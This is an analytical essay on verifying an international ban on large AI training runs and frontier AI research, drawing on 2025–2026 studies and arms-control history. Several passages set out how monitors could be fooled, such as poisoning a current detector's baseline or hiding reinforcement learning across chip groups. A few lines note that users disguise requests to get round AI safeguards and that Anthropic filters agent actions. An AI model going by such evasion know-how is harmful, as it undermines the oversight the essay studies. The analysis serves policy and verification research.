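| Limits on connections | How much data passes between groups of chips | The groups are not jointly training a large model | Slower loading of models, some rewiring | Small prototype |
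| Measuring power | The current each chip draws | The work resembles what the owner declared | A sensor for each chip or rack | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Network taps and rerunning | Fingerprints of data, then a verdict | A sample of the declared work is genuine | Guarded computers at each site | Designs, and tests of some parts |
| Controls built into the chip | Records signed by the chip | Potentially everything the chip did | Perhaps replacing millions of chips | Not secure against states |

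### Switching off and standing guard

A meter on the supply cable, or even a thermal image, can easily show whether a large data centre is off. The check reveals nothing about the owner's models or customers. But the owner loses the use of the chips, and can turn them back on within hours of deciding to break the agreement.

The chips could keep running under permanent inspection. Inspectors could count machines, watch the doors, check the cabling and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. This is convincing for detecting moved or rewired chips, but inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. To find out, they would have to read the owner's logs and code, which companies and governments guard closely.

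According to the notes to the earlier draft treaty, published by If Anyone Builds It, chips would probably have to stay off or under continuous guard until better equipment for remote monitoring existed. Current equipment probably has security flaws that a chip's owner could exploit.

### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could let chips run but limit how much data passes between groups of them. This would hamper large training runs, in which the groups constantly share updates to the model, but not inference, in which each group can work alone and only needs to receive and send text.

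*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much communication between groups of chips is needed to train and to run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the adjustments from one training step take up 1.34 terabytes. If a step lasts ten seconds, each group of chips must send and receive more than 100 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips serving customers might produce 720,000 tokens a second, which at two bytes per token is only 1.4 megabytes a second. Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much communication.

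They tested the idea on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training a model with 8 billion parameters sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while generating text sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images came closest to training, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second, so a limit of one megabyte a second separated training from generation in every test.

They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, the training method in which sites exchange their changes only occasionally. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst of at least 150 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm. A cheat could try to spread each exchange over a longer time, but for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, sending 1.34 terabytes at one megabyte a second would take more than two weeks.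 The chips could then train for less than an hour and a half before the next exchange. Compression would help, but the data would have to shrink several hundredfold to remove most of the delay.

The prototype took little work, and its developers think engineers could install simple software versions within weeks. They also call it trivial to fool, because the monitoring software runs on the owner's machines. A treaty would need something physical, such as slow cables that inspectors can examine. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives controls of this type its highest rating for readiness, but the rating means only that nothing technical prevents their use, not that they would withstand a government trying to get round them.

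Connection limits also don't prevent training within a single group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and slow links to everything else. If these were H100s, one group could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months without breaking the limit, though it would need about 600 years to reach 10^27. Groups of 16 would take five years to reach 10^24, but companies often use dozens of chips to serve their largest models to customers. Connection limits therefore suit a ban with a high threshold much better than one with a low threshold.

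### Measuring the current

A chip's power use rises and falls many times a second as the chip switches between kinds of calculation, and training produces a different pattern from inference. Inspectors can record this pattern with a sensor clamped around the supply cable, without touching the chip or seeing any data.

One approach is to train a program on labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work. Two earlier studies from 2026 did this. One used measurements of the current drawn by a chip and identified training with 97% accuracy, while the other used readings from the chips' built-in monitoring and reached 98%. Both programs did worse when the operator disguised the training in ways the labelled examples did not include. In the worst cases, the program using built-in monitoring detected only 43% of the disguised training, and the one using current detected 48%. Adding a second test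 to the current-based program raised its detection rate to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a program only what permitted work looks like, so that it would flag anything else. He recorded more than 23 hours of the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When he hid 188 short bursts of training among ordinary inference, the program detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

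The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 100,000 chips raised false alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. Because a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raise one together. The test used only one chip, so it can't show how well that would work.

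The method is most vulnerable when inspectors record permitted work, which they have to do on the owner's chips. If they leave out a legitimate activity by mistake, the program raises constant alarms and they notice. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the program may learn to accept training. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 contaminated samples to 340 clean ones, or about a minute and a half of training in half an hour, made the program miss all training that shared the chip with inference. The program still flagged more than 99% of openly declared training, so an inspector who tested it with such a run would have suspected nothing. Guards would therefore have to control the chips closely during the recording.

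### Where training and inference overlap

Connection limits and current sensors work only if training looks different from inference, and reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart. A developer gives the model a large set of problems, and the model writes many attempts at each. A program grades the attempts, and the developer then adjusts the weights to make the good ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference and accounts for much of the computation, and during that work a sensor's readings would be the same as when a chatbot answers customers.

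Suppose a government has 1,000 declared groups of 128 chips each, all officially serving customers. It could have 999 of them write attempts and send the text to the last group, which would make all the adjustments to the model's weights internally. Text takes up so little space that the traffic would look normal. The other groups would need the improved weights from time to time, but the government could train only a small set of added numbers and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If that set were a hundredth the size of a 671-gigabyte model, sending it over a connection of one megabyte per second would take less than two hours. Current sensors might catch the group that makes the adjustments, but not the other 999.

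Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this as an unsolved weakness and do not estimate how much a developer could gain by cheating. The gain could be large, since reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. A treaty would also have to specify whether the computation used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning counts towards the training limit. If it did not, a developer could greatly improve an existing model while reporting very little training.

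Inspectors could check which model the chips are running instead of whether the chips are training one. If the parties allow only registered models, running a model that has been improved by reinforcement learning breaks the rule, because its weights no longer match the registered ones. Inspectors need evidence of the calculation itself to detect this.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

An owner can declare what each chip did, and inspectors can rerun a random sample of that work to see whether they get the same result. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a way for two governments to do this without trusting each other or each other's computers. The paper follows a single chatbot request through the system, but the same steps apply to training.

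The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow, with prior approval, a declared run of 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s. Such a run would last about three days and might have 10,000 steps.

1. **Commitment.** Before the run, the owner gives the inspectors a hash of the code, the data and the starting weights. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The owner can no longer swap the files, but the inspectors have not seen them.
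2. **Recording.** Every ten steps, the owner saves the state of the model and sends the inspectors its hash. Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, produce hashes of everything that enters or leaves the cluster.
3. **Challenge.** The saved states divide the run into 1,000 segments. When it is over, the inspectors choose 30 of these at random.
4. **Opening.** The owner loads the saved states and data for those segments into guarded computers inside the data centre. These recalculate the hashes. If one does not match, the owner has failed.
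5. **Rerun.** The computers repeat the ten steps of each segment. The machine that does the heavy arithmetic never receives the result the owner claimed, so it cannot simply copy it.
6. **Comparison.** A much simpler device compares the new result with the owner's. Three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, must agree before a verdict leaves the room. The inspectors learn the verdict and nothing else.

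Each segment contains 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s can repeat in a little over four hours, so repeating 30 segments takes five or six days. The chips' owner could cheat by declaring a harmless run, skipping part of it and using the chips for something else. If the owner invented a tenth of the segments, 30 checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one invented segment. If the owner invented only a hundredth, the chance would be 26%, and inspectors would need 300 checks to raise it to 97%.

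The comparison is difficult because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so two runs of the same program may not match exactly even if nobody has cheated. Cankaya proposes recording whatever affects the order, such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip processed together. He has used this method to reproduce inference exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters. Training is harder to check because the chips exchange so much data that tapping the internal cables would be expensive. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, he therefore recommends starting with a demonstration for inference alone.

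A successful rerun shows that the declared work was real. It does not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors also need a balance like the one the IAEA draws up for plutonium:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours needed for the declared work

Power meters help by showing when a chip was busy, but small errors add up. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error over a year is equivalent to 1,000 chips working full time, which could do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 13 times the strictest proposed limit but only about a hundredth of the loosest.

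Random checks have the same limitation. Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the declared records are false, however many records there are. But 0.1% of the work of a million chips equals the output of 1,000 chips.

Inspectors can also make sure that a machine is not holding a hidden model by filling its memory with random numbers and then asking for some of them back. The machine can return them promptly only if it has kept them all. Tests described in samdorey's *Memory Wipes* suggest that this would take about 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or around 24 hours if the disks were included.

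Most of this system exists only as a design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) specifies a network tap that neither side has to take on trust. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

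### Controls inside the chip

The most complete evidence would come from the chip itself. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of every program and model the chip ran. A stricter version would stop the chip from working unless it regularly received a new licence, so even a stolen or hidden chip would soon become useless.

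The record is only as reliable as the chip, and the history of chip security is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in products of this type made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

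A cheaper option is to put a second, simpler processor next to the existing chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues still gave chip-based controls their lowest rating, which is for methods without even a working prototype.

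Manufacturers could also make chips that can run models but not train them. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper warns that a determined state might still train models on these, so a treaty would need chips designed specifically to prevent training. Such chips would not stop reinforcement learning either, since they could run the model's attempts at tasks while a few ordinary chips adjusted the model.

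### Six layers of verification

Since every method has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, proposes using several at once. It splits verification into four jobs. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did no other work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. The paper describes six "layers", each a set of related methods that could do all four jobs without help from the other layers.

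| Layer | How it catches a violation | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records its own work | Openly tested designs, a way to check that a finished chip matches its design, and adoption by chipmakers |
| Network taps | Data on the cables does not fit the declared work | Suitable taps, programs to analyse the data, and computers both sides can guard |
| Power and other sensors | The chips use more power or time than the declared work needs | Better predictions of power use, tests for faked records, and tamper-proof enclosures |
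| Whistleblowers | An employee reports it | Protection and rewards, but little new technology |
| Interviews | Employees contradict each other | Regular access to staff |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | Nothing new, but success is uncertain |

The three human layers could start soon. Companies listed 287 people as contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and many people on a secret project of that size might reveal it. But a government can choose a small, loyal team, which can be even smaller if AI does more of the engineering.

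The three technical layers need much more work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them until researchers make substantial progress on the problems in the table. Most of those problems had received little or no attention by early 2025. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of devices. Scher and Thiergart thought that most methods needed years of development. The tests from 2026 are early work on the second and third layers, but they were limited. Kimpson used a single chip and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used four chips and say they barely touched on security.

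Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months could do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a violation of the 10^24 limit could be too small for the scheme to catch. They accept that sensors in particular have a margin of error that could let small projects go undetected. The scheme is much better suited to a ban that begins at 10^27 FLOP, at least until better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous.

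### Monitoring that reveals too much

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each government was weighing how much uncertainty it could accept against how much spying the inspections would allow. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

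The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use the conflict between monitoring and security to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to be confident that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is enough to reassure one side and safe for the other to allow. Sometimes no such level exists, even though both sides would prefer that they both kept the limit.

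Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that the severity of this conflict depends partly on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how closely the two are integrated. Missile silos are distinctive and stand apart from civilian industry, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to enter a factory full of trade secrets to find out which. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, although disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed.

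Daley places AI between these two cases. A large data centre is as easy to spot as a missile silo, but its chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military on the same day. Inspectors checking the chips could learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites matter to its armed forces.

He argues that better monitoring can make this worse. Even a series of bare confirmations that a company has complied might show how often it runs experiments. An intelligence service could combine them with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until better AI can extract more. A government that fears this will restrict what inspectors see. Its rival then becomes less certain that the government is complying, and domestic critics of the agreement press the rival to demand more access. That demand makes the first government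 more fearful. Daley is discussing an agreement to declare large training runs, but a ban would require at least as much monitoring.

The opposing view is that technology can give inspectors the evidence they need without revealing secrets. A human inspector remembers what he sees in a weapons plant. An article in Lawfare argues that a program can protect secrets better, because both sides can read its code in advance and confirm that it keeps and transmits only the agreed answer. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the company Anthropic have demonstrated such a check. Nuclear inspectors developed a similar device, which measures a warhead's radiation and shows them only whether the warhead passed.

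The rerunning method is a good answer to part of Daley's argument. His spiral depends on each gain in assurance bringing a comparable loss of secrecy, and this method largely avoids that loss because inspectors receive only a verdict, not data. Daley acknowledges that such methods can limit what the check itself reveals. But a rival could still infer more by combining the results with other intelligence, and governments would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

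Privacy-preserving checks also depend on the machines that run them. The partners in the demonstration were not adversaries, but the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding something in the hardware. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. His design therefore lets each side use its own computers and compare the answers. The only parts both must trust are simple ones such as glass-fibre splitters, which they can examine under a microscope. Some information could still leak. For example, a dishonest inspector's computer could send out one bit each time it deliberately gave a wrong answer. To limit this, Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of faults.

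Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for shared machines. They let an owner convince inspectors that a calculation was correct without showing them the data. In one test, an A100 took more than 13 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters, whereas the pass itself should take less than a second. That may be practical for a small random sample of inference, but training involves far more computation.

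Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest to check. The notes published by If Anyone Builds It would allow less invasive checks there, because governments might otherwise refuse to sign. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably choose such a site, which already has guards, vetted staff and a plausible reason to keep inspectors out. Armed forces would find connection limits and power sensors easier to accept than rerunning, since neither requires them to disclose their files, but these two methods are also the most likely to miss reinforcement learning.

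## Monitoring research

The checks described so far cover where chips are and what they compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues also prohibits some research. The closest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans work that looks much like permitted medical research from the outside.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Negotiators defined the ban by purpose because the same materials have both peaceful and military uses. A laboratory has to grow anthrax whether it is testing a vaccine or making a weapon. The ban does not mention research, so scientists may study how a germ causes disease as long as they do not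 develop a weapon.

The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around 1973, soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines but secretly worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

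In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and no foreigner had the right to investigate on site. An outside team settled the question only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

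Defectors exposed the programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris and described work that Western governments had badly underestimated. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts denied everything, and they left with strong suspicions but no proof. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Alibek defected to the United States and provided far more detail. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

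Those experts knew which buildings to visit and still could not prove a violation. A biological programme has no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that nuclear inspectors look for, because a single vial can grow into a large stock within weeks and staff can destroy a culture with heat in hours.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected sites. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined violator but would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. Supporters thought that imperfect visits would still deter some cheating, but the talks collapsed that year. In 2022 the members set up a working group whose seven topics included compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The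 Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026) reported that the group had agreed on some text at its August 2026 session but had little time left to finish.

Restricted AI research would be at least as hard to recognise as weapons research in a vaccine laboratory, because developing an algorithm requires no fermenter or freezer and a researcher can memorise its main idea.

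### Why the ban would cover research at all

The draft restricts research because better algorithms would gradually undo the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues worry especially about sudden jumps, because a treaty body could foresee steady progress and lower its limits in time. They also note that people learn from far less data than current models need, which suggests much more efficient methods are possible. Such a method might come from outside deep learning, the approach behind today's models, and need little computing from the start.

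The draft also covers research that would weaken verification. More efficient chips, for example, would let a hidden data centre do the same work with less electricity.

Under the draft, an international office would divide covered research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that must stop. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Each state would have to set penalties for it and create a secure channel for scientists to report accidental prohibited discoveries.

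### How much computing a new idea needs

Inspectors watching the chips would catch most useful research if it always needed a large cluster. To test whether it does, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then estimated the computation and hardware used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. The table shows some examples, with hardware given in H100 equivalents.

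| Innovation | Year | What it does | Computation (FLOP) | Hardware in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Shares the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up a central calculation without changing the result | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
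| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Reduces the memory a model needs while running | 1.6 × 10^23 | Not given |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not given |

One H100 running at a realistic speed could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in little more than a day. Barnett found that a cap of 8 H100s and a cap at the amount of computation used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 would each have ruled out only about half of the innovations he studied. He concludes that caps on computing alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

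The 2025 draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Barnett's list gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 16 of those 23, or about 70%, needed no more hardware than such a cluster. Each of the 36 used less than 10^24 FLOP in total, so the prohibition on larger training runs would not have stopped any of them. Twenty-four stayed below 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which monitoring begins.

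Only one of the 15 innovations from before 2022 used more than 10^22 FLOP, compared with seven of the eight from 2024. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about nine months to repeat the experiments behind multi-head latent attention. Barnett estimates that the computation used to develop innovations, excluding those that needed almost none, has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s, and the draft's limits would obstruct it.

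That trend may partly reflect what researchers could afford. Barnett expects people with few chips to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that suit small machines. His figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. They cover only pre-training, although much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. The published figures therefore show only the computing power used for some successful papers, which may be less than the whole research effort used and more than a careful researcher would need.

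A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Experiments that removed known improvements from a small model explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow.

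The larger of these was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data.

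A hidden laboratory with 16 chips would therefore gain much less from such an idea than a company with 100,000, but it might still be able to find one. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they were enough to show the transformer pulling ahead. But a forecast from models that small can be badly wrong, so a project would want to check it with a large run. Chip monitoring is more likely to detect that run than the research that led to it.

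### How many researchers matter

Inspectors could also monitor the people whose work matters for frontier AI. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) puts their number at thousands to tens of millions, depending on whom one counts, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. The 2025 draft gives figures for several groups.

| Group | Approximate number |
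|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust to build a frontier model | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is rough. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3, to get 2,708, then raised the total to allow for companies that publish no list. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, puts the number of people with the necessary skills lower, in the hundreds or low thousands.

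A pair of interviewers who saw two people a day could interview about 440 in a working year. A dozen pairs could interview all 5,000 company researchers annually, but covering everyone who attends the conferences would take about 160 pairs.

Most of these people would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems plausible for companies and universities, which need investors, grants and publications. It is a poor guide to how a government that breaks the treaty itself would behave, since that government could exempt its own staff from prosecution. A state might also keep researchers away from secret projects by paying them to do other work. From 1994, an international centre in Moscow did this for Soviet weapons scientists who might otherwise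 have sold their skills abroad.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research but does not decide what research the ban should cover. He considers five of them prevention or encouragement more than verification in the usual sense.

| Group | Number | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Somebody has to talk or leave a trace |
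| Watching declared organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, advance approval of research plans | People working elsewhere |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, screening of what people ask models to do | Undeclared chips |
| Keeping tools and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Securing algorithms, and preventing or containing models that can do AI research | No evidence about a project that already has them |

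Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work offer the best chance of finding a secret project. He suggests copying the reward program of the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects from offenders and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that violates a treaty pays no fine, so other states would have to fund the rewards. Large rewards would also attract false reports, which could use up the draft's 20 challenge inspections a year.

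The Soviet case is a reason for some caution about relying on informants. If the biological programme had an average of 30,000 staff over the 16 years before Pasechnik left, it produced one senior defector in about 480,000 person-years. A secret AI project with 200 staff would accumulate 1,000 person-years in five years. At the Soviet rate, the chance of a defection in that time would be about 0.2%. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, nobody had offered them a reward, and most knew only part of the programme. AI researchers have friends and former colleagues abroad, and some believe that a superintelligence would kill them. Even if they were a hundred times as likely to defect, the chance would be only about 19%.

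Interviews do not depend on anyone volunteering. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff at the sites they visit. For AI, American and Chinese officials would ask researchers what they had worked on since the ban began, and could compare the answers with each other and with employment records. The draft would let the researcher's own government supervise, to prevent mistreatment or recruitment by a foreign service. Supervision makes the interviews easier to accept but less useful, because few people will accuse their government in front of one of its officials. In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, many scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors in private, which looked suspicious even though Iraq had no active weapons programme by then.

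Lie detectors would not help much. If 20 of 5,000 researchers were secretly doing prohibited work, a test that flagged 80% of the lying researchers and 10% of the honest ones would flag 16 violators and 498 innocent people. Scher accepts that the science is weak, and would use a suspicious result only as a reason to investigate further.

Inspectors could be stationed at declared companies, such as an OpenAI that had stopped developing new models and only sold access to old ones. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. They check procedures and equipment that everyone in the industry understands. An auditor at an AI company, by contrast, would have to notice that a few lines in a large codebase implemented a new training method, and anyone able to do that could also take the idea home. That is a serious drawback for an American company with Chinese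 auditors, or a Chinese company with American ones.

In 2026, Anthropic gave a small team from METR unusually deep access for an 11-week study of how much AI had sped up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

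METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative before publication, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Treaty auditors would have a different job, since they could report in secret and would look for violations instead of measuring the speed of research. But they would report to a rival government, the sort of reader Anthropic's redactions were meant to keep out.

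Automated code review might reduce this conflict. An AI model would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether anything appeared to break the rules. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. Scher names two difficulties: proving that the tool has been given all the code, and ensuring that nobody can fool it or turn it against the inspectors. Another possible difficulty is that a model good enough to recognise a new training algorithm may also be good enough to invent one, in which case the ban would depend on the kind of model it is supposed to contain.

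Companies and governments that discover a better algorithm in secret will eventually want to use it on a large number of chips, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Scher therefore recommends reviewing the code for monitored training runs and comparing it with a list of known methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research, even if inspectors did not know where it took place. The rerunning scheme described earlier could confirm that the owner submitted the code that actually ran.

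Reviewing the code that projects submit for training would be one of the more useful checks, because inspectors could search files they already hold instead of looking for ideas. It would miss improvements in training data, which can make a model more capable even if the code stays the same. It would also miss a project with enough hidden chips to train its own models, since that project would never submit code.

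### When AI does the research

Most of these checks assume that people do the research. However, Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported the company's own estimate that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. AI took some part in more than 90% of the work. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any of the work, so people still had a role in all of it.

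Other measures show the same trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems reproduce research results. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored close to the maximum.

Until AI can do this research alone, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and either could reveal it. After that, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. It no longer needs human researchers, who might defect or reveal their work when interviewed at conferences. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for a research ban because hidden chips could run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

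Running a large number of AI agents need not take many chips. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If each writes 50 tokens a second, and an H100 serving many agents at once can produce 1,000 tokens a second, then 1,500 H100s could run all 30,000. They would draw about 2 MW, well below the level at which satellites begin to miss data centres. Larger models and agents that read long documents would need more chips, and the experiments would need chips of their own. Still, a government could hide the equivalent of a very large research staff in a building that uses no more electricity than a couple of hospitals.

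On declared chips, automated research might be easier to monitor than human research, because software can record everything a model reads and writes, while inspectors cannot read a scientist's thoughts. Few people would object to the model's loss of privacy. Anthropic already screens each action its agents propose before they carry it out. According to Soni, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or over 21,000 actions. The company blocks them for its own reasons, and a treaty body would also need proof that no agents were working outside the filter. Users could try to disguise research as something harmless, as they already do to get round other safeguards.

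The alternative is to allow only approved models to run. This conflicts with the draft's promise that people could keep using existing AI. If models already in use can do restricted research, the parties must either withdraw them or screen every user's requests. Scher suggests keeping future models poor at research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data, but he acknowledges that no test can currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Such limits also wouldn't affect existing models, which anyone with a copy of the weights could continue to run on undeclared chips.

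### Where to draw the line and whom to watch

Jerry Kaplan's objection that nobody can separate research leading to superintelligence from other research applies fully here. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, and leaves an international office to decide what that means. Barnett's list shows how hard that would be. One of the techniques in DeepSeek-V3 comes from a 2014 paper about simulating fuel combustion more efficiently on graphics chips, and byte-pair encoding entered language models through work on translating rare words. A reviewer would have had little reason to stop either project.

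Scher and colleagues reply that the office could revise its categories and answer researchers' questions, and that work on particular applications would stay legal. This would settle many ordinary cases, but it would not help with a discovery whose importance becomes clear only years later, and they admit that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. The rule would probably have to be fairly broad to work, and they accept that it may need to be broad within AI even if it does little damage to other fields.

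An unclear rule could also deter useful work. Under the draft, states might lift the ban once researchers had a long record of solving problems in controlling AI. Some of that research requires experiments with training methods, and a method that makes a model follow instructions better usually makes it more useful too. If scientists avoided such work for fear of prosecution, the ban could delay the progress that would allow states to lift it.

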